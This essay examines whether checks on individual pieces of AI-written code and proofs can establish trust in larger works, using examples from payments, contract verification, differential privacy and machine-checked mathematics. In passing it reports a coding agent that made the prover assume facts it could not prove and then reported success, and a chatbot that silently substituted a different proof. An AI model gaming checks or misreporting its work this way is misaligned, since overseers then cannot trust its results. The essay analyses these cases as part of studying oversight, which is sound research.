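# Whether checks on the parts of AI work can establish trust in the whole

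## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems write programs, prove theorems and run experiments, and they are strongest where a machine can check the result. People combine many such results into larger works, such as codebases, engineering designs and research programmes, and anyone who relies on a larger work has to decide how far to trust it. One view is that the checks are enough, since a work made entirely of checked pieces ought to be sound. The opposing view is that the whole has properties, and reflects decisions, that no check on a single piece evaluates. The dispute matters for the oversight of AI because AI now produces pieces faster than people can read them, and nobody has a comparably quick way to judge wholes.

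### Tests, proofs and reviews

Most checks compare a piece of work with a specification, a statement of what the work must do. The specification of a sorting program might require it to return a list in ascending order. A test runs the program on a few chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. A proof is a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification on every possible input, written so that a small, trusted program can confirm each step. In a review, a person or another AI model reads the work and judges it against a written specification or, sometimes, only from experience. A per-step check is a test, proof or review of one piece of work, considered apart from the whole it will join.

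In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used tests, proofs and reviews on the same AI-written code. Coding agents wrote security software, including encryption routines and a version of SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, and Philipp ran about 1,600 tests. Individual checks still missed some faults. One encoding routine passed every proof, and passed its tests at the smallest setting, but further tests showed that it gave wrong results at larger settings. In another case, a human reviewer found that an agent that could not complete a proof had inserted a command that made the prover assume the missing facts, then reported success.

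A proof covers all inputs, which makes it the strongest check available, but it establishes only that the program agrees with the specification. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the sorting specification above, because an empty list is in order. A prover won't detect that flaw in the specification, so somebody has to notice it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the designers assume that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. Even in that system, a specification becomes trusted only through human review.

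### Why AI is strongest where checks are automatic

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to give a helpful answer, the score usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences. When the task is to do a sum or write a program, a few lines of code can compute the score by checking whether the answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests. A score computed this way is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" and used a very simple version, with a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

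*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a checking program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to game than a learned scorer, provided that it measures what the developers want. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* generalizes this, saying that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. According to the essay, a task suits training when people agree on what a good solution looks like, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

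The record in programming fits the argument fairly well. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI-assisted software development task by task and concludes that the decisive variable is "not difficulty but verifiability". On SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix real software issues, scores rose from under 2% in October 2023 to 95% on a cleaned-up version in June 2026. Where no mechanical check exists, as with the accuracy of generated documentation, the review found thinner evidence and failures that nobody notices at first. Automatic grading also misses errors. In one audit the review cites, about one in five of the leading agents' fixes that had been counted as successful were wrong but had passed weak tests.

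If a program can grade work during training, it can also grade the work on delivery, which raises the hope that checkable work is also easy to oversee. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes a strong version of this argument. Proof used to take too much work for ordinary software. Proving seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann argues that if AI writes the proofs, this takes far less human work, and it hardly matters how often the AI produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. People could then stop looking at AI-written code, much as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces. Kleppmann grants that the difficulty would move to the specification, but regards this as progress, since a specification is far quicker to write than a proof.

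That seems right for a single piece of code with a good specification. But large works have many pieces, and each piece usually has its own specification.

### Two correct modules and a double charge

Suppose an online shop takes payments through two modules, a sender and a charger. The sender's specification requires it to send the payment request, and to send it again if no confirmation arrives within ten seconds. The charger's specification requires it to charge the card once for every valid request and return a confirmation.

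Both specifications are sensible. The sender retries because networks lose messages, and giving up after one unanswered request would lose sales. The charger accepts a second identical request because customers sometimes buy the same thing twice, and ignoring it would also lose sales. Both components are easy to check. An engineer can connect the sender to a dummy service that never replies and confirm that the second request goes out on time, then test that the charger makes one charge for one request and two for two. A prover could show that either component meets its specification for all inputs, and a reviewer reading only that component's file would find little to object to.

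A customer buys something for $40. The sender transmits the request, and the charger takes $40 from the card and returns a confirmation, which the network loses. After ten seconds the sender transmits the request again, as its specification requires. The second request is also valid, so the charger takes another $40, as its own specification requires, and the customer has paid $80 in total.

Both modules meet their specifications. The outcome breaks the rule of at most one charge per purchase, but neither specification contains that rule, and neither module currently has the information to enforce it. The sender cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost confirmation. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, opens with this uncertainty. To the charger, a repeated request looks the same as a second purchase. The fault is an interaction failure,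 meaning that it arises from how the two modules act on one another, so engineers cannot find it by testing each module alone.

The usual repair is an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeated requests as one operation. Leach explains how the payments company Stripe uses these keys in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. The sender attaches a unique key to the request and reuses it on every retry. When the charger receives a key it has already processed, it returns the stored result without charging again. The repair has to change both modules' interface contracts, meaning what each module assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

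The fault is old and well understood, but it still turns up in new systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a version of it in a draft protocol for payments by AI agents. The draft protocol adds a payment to the running total before returning the reply, so it can count the payment twice if the reply is lost and the sender retries. The analysis showed this in a formal model, not in running software. AI agents also face the sender's dilemma when they use tools. In the *RetryBench* (2026) test cases, a tool call times out. Retrying completes the task if the call failed, but creates a duplicate if the call went through without the agent seeing it.

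Keys do not end the matter, because payment providers eventually forget them. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied payment pipelines that crash, restart, and process again everything since their last saved state. The customer pays twice if the provider forgets the key before the repeated request arrives. To rule that out, the key's lifetime must exceed the greatest age that a record can reach before its second processing. Sharma computes this age as a sum:

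time between saves + minimum pause between saves + downtime + restart delay + time to clear the backlog + lateness that the data source allows

Some of the numbers are in the engine's settings, one is in a job definition, the assumed downtime is in the operators' handbook, and the key's lifetime is in the provider's documentation. Each can look reasonable to someone reading only that file. Sharma's checker reported 305 faults involving durations across a set of generated pipelines, and the most informative single file was enough to reveal only 35 of them. The study establishes the mechanism, partly by running it on real messaging software, but it doesn't show how common the fault is, because Sharma built the pipelines and has no field data.

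### The argument in five steps

The general argument runs as follows.

1. AI does best on tasks whose results a machine can check.
2. People build large works by joining the results of such tasks.
3. Some properties that matter belong to the whole, and checks on the parts do not settle them.
4. No other cheap check settles them either, whether by testing the whole or by dividing the judgement about it into small judgements.
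5. So the trust that the parts have earned does not carry over to the whole.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why the question has become pressing. The review by Michels and colleagues describes an extreme case of premise 2, in which a developer ran about a hundred coding agents at once on a single codebase and neither read the generated code nor followed the individual tasks. The conclusion depends logically on premises 3 and 4, which have to be true of the same properties. The whole may still be perfectly good. The conclusion is only that good results on the parts are not enough to show this in the respects that premise 3 specifies.

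"Properties" in premise 3 covers at least three different things. A system-level property is a fact about how the assembled whole behaves, such as that the shop never charges twice for one purchase. An architectural choice is a decision about how to divide and connect the work. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote the logic of an encryption scheme separately for different settings, when one shared version would have been enough. Every copy can pass its checks, but anyone who later needs to correct the scheme must find and change each one.

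A direction-setting decision concerns which question to pursue, which goal to measure, or when to stop. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering a body of research, where someone must judge whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Sound experiments on an unpromising question would still pass every check that applies to an experiment.

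### Three senses of "unverifiable"

It is tempting to call all of this unverifiable, and the word can carry three claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that the checks people ran did not cover the property. In Philipp's SSH software, the agent's code put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the session keys. Nobody had specified the order, so no proof covered it, and every proof succeeded. An ordinary test with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, exposed the mistake: the opening exchange appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that failing a check is evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing shows only that the check found none of the failures it covers.

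A stronger claim is that a check exists but is impractical. The verifier's-law essay gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in one sentence but which would take years to test in a general population. A check can also be too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does.

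The strongest claim is that no check could settle the matter, however many resources it used. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses "unverifiable" only for tasks where the missing information has no determinate value, so neither a better model nor fuller input can supply it. For example, if people simply differ over which of two logos is better, there may be nothing further to find out.

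Premise 1 depends on the claim that checking takes too many resources, and the threshold is very low because training repeats its check an enormous number of times. A check that takes a week is useless in training but may be quite practical to do once, before a bridge opens. So AI can be weak at a task because training lacks a reward for it, even though people can still judge the result well. Premise 2 makes no claim about verifiability. Premise 3 requires only the weakest sense, that checks on the parts don't cover the property. Premise 4 depends on the claim about resources again, but with a much higher threshold: checking must take too many resources to do even once, given what is at stake. No step requires that checking be impossible, and going from "no test covered this" to "nobody could check this" skips premise 4.

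Most of the disagreement is about that premise. The $40 purchase supports premise 3 but not premise 4, since an engineer who connects the two modules and drops one confirmation will see the double charge within a minute. Sharma's faults are harder to catch that way. A tester who simulates outages of up to five minutes finds 15% of the duration faults, however many trials the tester runs, and has to simulate outages of up to twelve hours to find them all. Sharma's own checker finds them in microseconds by collecting the numbers and comparing them, though it was harder to realise that someone should make the comparison.

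Factored cognition, the proposal to divide the judgement into small questions, faces a different difficulty when applied to the safety of advanced AI. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough there, because some of the small questions still require judgement and the uncertainties in the answers are correlated. So premise 4 looks false for the shop, arguable for Sharma's pipelines before anyone has written the checker, and much more plausible for the safety of advanced AI.

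## Properties that checks on the parts can settle

Premise 3 is only that some properties of the whole escape checks on the parts. Such checks can settle many others. If no module of a program ever writes outside the program's memory, the program never does either, however many modules it has. A property of this kind is compositional, which means that the whole is sure to have it if every part has it and the parts are joined by stated rules. Following those rules usually takes a further check at every join, and that check is easy to leave out.

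### Contracts that fit

Suppose a prover confirms that function A always returns a number x ≥ 0, and that function B, which divides 100 by x, gives the right answer whenever x > 0. If somebody then feeds A's output into B, the program will crash when A returns 0, even though both proofs are correct.

The missing check concerns the join: A's guarantee has to imply B's assumption. It doesn't, because x ≥ 0 leaves room for 0, and an automatic prover finds that counterexample immediately. An engineer can then change A so that it never returns 0, or extend B to handle 0. The logic goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). With letters for the conditions, it runs:

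Suppose A turns any state satisfying P into one satisfying Q, and B turns any state satisfying Q′ into one satisfying R. If Q implies Q′, then A followed by B turns any state satisfying P into one satisfying R.

In the example Q is x ≥ 0 and Q′ is x > 0, so the implication fails and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Dafny, a programming language built for verification, applies this rule at every function call. Programmers write each function's assumptions in "requires" clauses and its guarantees in "ensures" clauses. When one function calls another, the verifier checks the caller using the called function's contract, not its code. The work therefore grows with the number of functions and calls, and a team can verify a program of ten thousand functions without any person or machine considering all of it at once. Premise 3 is false for any property that people manage to express in contracts,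 provided they also check the joins.

Checks on the parts can rule out the online shop's double charge if the system uses idempotency keys. The sender guarantees one key per purchase, and the charger guarantees at most one charge per key. Together, these contracts ensure at most one charge per purchase, as long as the charger stores each key for long enough, an assumption that failed in Sharma's pipelines. The hard part was noticing that the contracts had to refer to purchases.

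Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle and prove nothing. Suppose A and B each promise to send a message eventually if the other does. Both can keep their promises by staying silent forever, so the promises don't prove that a message will arrive. Yet some circular arguments are sound. If A and B each promise to output only zeros for as long as they have received only zeros, and both start with a zero, then neither can be the first to output anything else. Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications* (1993), worked out when such reasoning is valid. Roughly, it works for promises that nothing bad will happen and can fail for promises that something good eventually will. An engineer has to know the theorem to tell whether a circular argument is sound, because the individual contracts don't show it.

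### Adding up time and privacy

For some properties, the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts. If three steps run one after another and take at most 20, 30 and 50 milliseconds, the whole takes at most 100 milliseconds. Sharma's rule for the lifetime of a key was also a sum.

Even here, a bound checked on each part must still hold when the parts run together. A step that takes 20 milliseconds on an idle processor may take longer when it shares the processor with other steps. Graham's *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (1969) shows that when several processors share a list of tasks in a fixed order of priority, making every task shorter can make the whole job finish later, because the tasks land on different processors in a different order. Checking that each task has become faster therefore doesn't establish that the job will finish sooner.

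Checking each data release separately may at first seem unable to protect privacy, because two releases can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose one department of a firm publishes the average salary of its ten employees, $50,000, and another publishes the average for the nine employees other than the manager, $48,000. The ten salaries total $500,000 and the nine total $432,000, so the manager earns $68,000. A reviewer who checked either figure alone would have correctly concluded that it didn't reveal anyone's salary.

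Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith found a way to make leaks countable in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), which introduced the idea now called differential privacy. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, so that the result is nearly as likely with or without any one person's data. Let M be the noisy procedure, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure has privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

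Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means nobody can learn much about any one person from the output. An exact average doesn't satisfy the condition for any finite ε, because changing one salary always changes the average.

The composition rule is addition. If one release has privacy loss ε₁ and another, with its own independent noise, has ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the probabilities multiply and so the exponents add. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so their combined results are at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely under one database as under its neighbour. This bound is loose for long series, and Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a tighter one in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010). For a hundred releases at 0.1 each, it gives about 6.3 instead of 10, if the publisher accepts a one-in-a-million chance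 that the guarantee fails.

So a stricter property that composes replaces one that doesn't ("this figure reveals nobody's salary"). The published averages are no longer exact, which is a real drawback, and somebody has to keep a running account of every release that draws on the same people's data. Otherwise, the two departments could each stay within a sensible limit but together exceed it.

### Properties that compare runs

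A test of a program usually checks whether one run was acceptable, but some requirements can't be checked that way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of them. It defines an ordinary property as a set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every one of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a condition on the set of all the program's runs taken together, such as a limit on their average response time. Secrecy is a more troublesome example. A program keeps a secret if its public output would have been the same had the secret been different, and a single run can't show this because it involves a comparison between runs.

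Suppose a specification allows a program to print 0 or 1 at random, whatever its secret bit is, so an observer learns nothing about the bit. A programmer then changes the program so that it always prints the secret bit. A check of individual runs finds no fault, because the specification still permits each output. Narrowing what a program may do never breaks properties of individual runs, but it can break secrecy, so a harmless-looking choice inside one part can undo an established guarantee. An engineer can catch this by checking pairs of runs. This involves running two copies side by side with different secrets, treating the pair as a single program, and checking whether the public outputs ever differ.

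Two systems that each keep their secrets can leak them once connected, as *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows. In outline, the first machine receives secret messages, sends out a random number of its own, and publicly announces whether the total is odd or even. The announcement gives nothing away, because the random messages mask the received ones. The second machine behaves in the same way. Suppose the two are connected so that each machine's random messages go to the other and both stop counting at the same moment. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only the first also counts secret messages from outside. If their announcements differ, everyone knows that an odd number of secret messages came in from outside.

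The masking worked only while the observer could not see the same noise twice. McCullough responded with a stricter condition called restrictiveness. If both halves of a connected system meet it, the whole system does too. As with differential privacy, this guarantee has a drawback, since some systems that are secure on their own fail the stricter condition.

### Where verified code meets the rest

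Ordinary properties with well-matched contracts still depend on whatever lies outside the proof. A verified program relies on an operating system, a network and file storage, and usually nobody has verified those. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems that run across several computers, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to see what problems this causes. All three have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers.

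The location of the bugs is more informative than their number. Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the study's finding that they lay in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can promise too little or too much. Their example is the rule that an operation happens at most once, which neither of the shop's modules had.

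This is good evidence that proofs settle what they cover. Fonseca and colleagues also reported that unverified distributed systems, in contrast, did have known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying to Faria, objected that the fair comparison is with systems on which people spent the same effort using other methods. That objection bears on whether verification is worth the effort, but it doesn't change where the bugs in the verified systems were found, which was at interfaces where one side had a contract and the other had only somebody's expectation of how it would behave.

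### Whether AI can write the contracts

If contracts make properties compositional, someone still has to write them. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can. They built DafnyCOMP, a set of 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. Dafny had verified every program with its original contracts. The researchers then deleted the contracts, kept the code, and asked 13 models to write new contracts that would allow Dafny to verify each program.

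The models almost always produced valid Dafny syntax, but very few of the programs verified. The paper gives an average of 3.7% with up to eight attempts per program, compared with 58% on an earlier benchmark of single functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 7%. The 3.7% seems to be a mistake, since the scores listed for the 13 models average about 1.3%, but both figures are far below 58%.

Xu and colleagues sorted 900 of the failures. In 39% of them, the contracts were too weak or didn't match across functions. For example, one function correctly added up the digits of a number, but its contract didn't guarantee a non-negative result. The next function required a non-negative input, so the proof of the whole program failed at that call. In another 22%, the annotations contradicted the code or were plainly false; one model inserted the claim that 0 ≥ 1. In 14%, the model failed to carry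 an argument through every repetition of a loop. The rest were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems.

The version that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference has 400 programs, including 100 with branching connections between functions. The best model tested on it verified 2% of the chains in eight attempts, and most models verified under 1%.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers, because the comparison with single functions mixes several difficulties and the models worked without feedback. The older benchmarks set a different task, and DafnyCOMP deliberately uses complicated functions. When Xu and colleagues built the benchmark, they had Claude 4 Sonnet translate 1,200 programs from Python, with up to ten rounds of feedback from the verifier, and 564 (47%) verified. In the test itself, with eight separate attempts and no feedback, the same model scored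 3.3%. The two tasks differ, since the model could shape code and contracts together in the first, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from working without the verifier's feedback.

More important for premise 3, every one of these failures was visible, because Dafny rejected the programs. The experiment shows that models were bad at making parts fit, not that verified parts fail to fit once the joins between them have passed their checks.

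The first version of the paper also blamed the architecture of language models, but later work makes that doubtful. On DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, the best model later reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and about 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. Single functions are the easier part of the problem. Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, took 755 tasks from four real software projects and had models fill in missing proofs, most of which depended on proofs elsewhere in the project. Giving the model related code from the same project raised the success rate by a relative 27%. But the contracts were already written, so this tested whether models could use them, not whether they could invent them. The strongest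 evidence that AI can now make very large numbers of pieces fit together comes from mathematics.

### Machine-checked mathematics

A mathematical proof is nearly ideal for checks on parts because it consists of lemmas, smaller results that later steps rely on, and its correctness doesn't depend on a network or operating system. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, confirms every step, including that each lemma supplies what the next step needs. People can therefore contribute to a proof without knowing or trusting one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, de Moura, comparing the mathematician to a program manager who sets a project's architecture while others fill the holes.

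No one has to read the lemmas either. If an AI states a useless lemma, the worst outcome is that a later step fails. Only the final theorem has to mean what people think it means. This has let AI-written proofs grow enormously. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 cores. A proof like this is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't reason across the boundaries between pieces.

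In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. According to Xena Project, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other papers that needed repairs and said this is normal for research mathematics.

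One sign error could spread through three papers because the later two relied on the construction without checking it. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. If the checker works and the theorem is the one intended, checking the parts is therefore enough to establish that the final theorem is true, and premise 3 does not apply.

In July 2026 somebody published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and both the proof checker Lean and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. The developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report, and a fix for nanoda's bug already existed.

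Lean has since gained con-leche, a checker with its own machine-checked proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that the compiler and the software con-leche runs on might still contain bugs, so Lean also ships a version in another language. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bugs unless someone asked it to. When several current checkers agree, bugs in the checker look like the smaller of the two worries.

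### What the theorem says

The larger worry is that the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Xena Project gives the example of a line of Lean that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but the damage is limited because no one could prove it. A stray extra condition is worse, because it can make the theorem much easier than the intended one, and Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

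A competent reader would spot the stray zero in seconds, but other statements rest on definitions that take far longer to read. Xena Project mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines outside Lean's carefully reviewed main library. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that theorem says, and Xena Project reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. It argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is the success of the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That inference is reasonable, but Lean's users hoped to avoid relying on this kind of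 judgement.

Sometimes the Lean code openly leaves out a paper's main theorem. Xena Project found this in around 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena Project wrote in November that people had still not made such checks for many of the papers, though it had no reason to expect them to fail.

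A similar but much smaller audit did find mismatches. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files behind claims on that website. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

The written argument can be wrong even when the theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot supplied a correct proof without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the new proof, but this did not confirm the original argument.

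Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They say that Lean hasn't checked the paper's lemma, but don't claim the lemma is false. They also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, but a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart.

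As *FaithSieve* (2026) points out, proving that a implies c does not show that a implies b and b implies c. Here, then, checking the whole does not establish the parts. The theorem is secure, but a mathematician who uses a lemma from the written paper elsewhere can't rely on Lean's check unless the formal version contains that same lemma.

Software can have the advantages of mathematics when someone can state a whole program's purpose as a theorem. In his lecture *Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that any file under a gigabyte, compressed at any level, decompresses to the original. The theorem is about three lines long, and a reader can understand it without looking at the program. It guarantees that users won't lose their data but not that the compressed files are any smaller, so a program that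 left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

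## How confidence in many parts combines

A machine-checked proof leaves almost no doubt about a lemma, but tests and reviews leave some doubt about every piece that passes them, and this doubt adds up across the pieces. This happens even with the simplest compositional property, being free of errors. A work is free of errors if none of its parts, or the joins between them, contains one.

### A thousand nearly certain parts

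Take a work with 1,000 parts, counting the joins as parts, each of which has a probability of 0.999 of being right after all the checks. If the errors are independent, so that an error in one part makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The work therefore has a 63% chance of containing an error, even though anyone who inspects a part at random will almost certainly find it correct. If each part is right with probability 0.9999, the chance that the whole is correct rises to 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90. To be 99% sure of the whole, a team needs each part to have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong.

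Real errors are rarely independent. The union bound avoids the assumption:

P(at least one part is wrong) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The probability that at least one part is wrong is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where p₁ is the probability that the first part is wrong, and so on. The sum can be too high, because it counts a case with two errors twice, but it can't be too low. For 1,000 parts with an error probability of 0.0001 each, the chance of any error is at most 0.1, however the errors are related. At 0.001 each, the sum is 1 and the bound is useless. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) traces the bound to George Boole in 1854 and compares joining uncertain conclusions to compressing an image. Each step loses a limited amount, so a few steps do little harm if the original is sharp enough.

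The true figure reaches the bound when no two errors occur together. At the other extreme, all the parts depend on one cause, so they are either all right or all wrong. If each part is right with probability 0.999, so is the whole. For parts of a given reliability, shared errors therefore make a flawless whole more likely. This is why it can be reasonable to trust a Lean proof of 13 million lines. Much of the remaining doubt is about one checker and one theorem statement, and it hardly grows with each added lemma.

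Long tasks give a rough test of the multiplication rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

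Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves can't settle the question. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a declining rate, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models. When the task required twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the same first steps, apparently in large part because the prompt contained longer lists. So multiplying step reliabilities measured in short tasks may overestimate the reliability of a long task.

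### When one wrong part ruins the whole

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that every part is right, which is sometimes the wrong measure. It is the right measure for a proof, since one false lemma can leave the theorem unproved, and for a travel plan that must satisfy every constraint. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on the failures of AI agents, reports that agents often satisfy most of the constraints and still fail the task.

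An encyclopedia with one wrong date is still a good one. For a work like that, the expected number of errors matters more than the chance of having none. In the example with 0.999 confidence in each part, that number is one. The expected number of errors in the whole is the sum of the expected numbers in the parts, whether or not the errors are independent. Software lies between works like this and those that a single error ruins. A fault in a seldom-used export menu is a nuisance, but one that corrupts memory can make the rest of the program fail.

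The harm from an error also depends on whether it can be corrected. If a later step exposes the error and the agent can go back and fix it, the only loss is time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* suggests that agents do badly on long tasks partly because most of them have little ability to detect and undo an early mistake. Duplication can also help, for example by having several agents attempt each step and vote, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

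### Ten studies with one method

Shared errors cause harm when the parts are pieces of evidence for a single conclusion. Suppose ten studies use the same method to test whether a system is safe, and all ten results favour "safe". If the method is valid, each study has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result when the system is safe and a 0.3 probability when it is not.

One favourable study is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies whatever odds a person gave beforehand. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply as well:

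3^10 = 59,049

Someone who began with even odds would end up putting the chance that the system is unsafe at 1 in 59,050.

Now allow a 10% chance that the method is invalid and gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is safe. Every study uses the method, so it is valid for all ten or for none. The probability of ten favourable results is:

- if the system is safe, 0.9 × 0.9^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.3487
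- if it is unsafe, 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349

The ratio is 0.3487/0.0349, or about 10. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance that the system is unsafe is now 1 in 11. Almost all of that chance comes from the case in which the method was invalid.

More studies of the same kind barely help. The ratio is 2.5 after one favourable study, 5 after two, 7.5 after three and 9 after four, but it cannot exceed 10, because an invalid method would keep producing favourable results. One favourable study by a different method, with the same error rates and an independent 10% chance of being invalid, would raise a ratio of 10 to 25. A reviewer who checks the ten studies individually may find each of them correctly done and still miss the 10% chance that their shared method is invalid. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this in safety assessments for advanced AI, where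 many papers could rest on one mistaken assumption.

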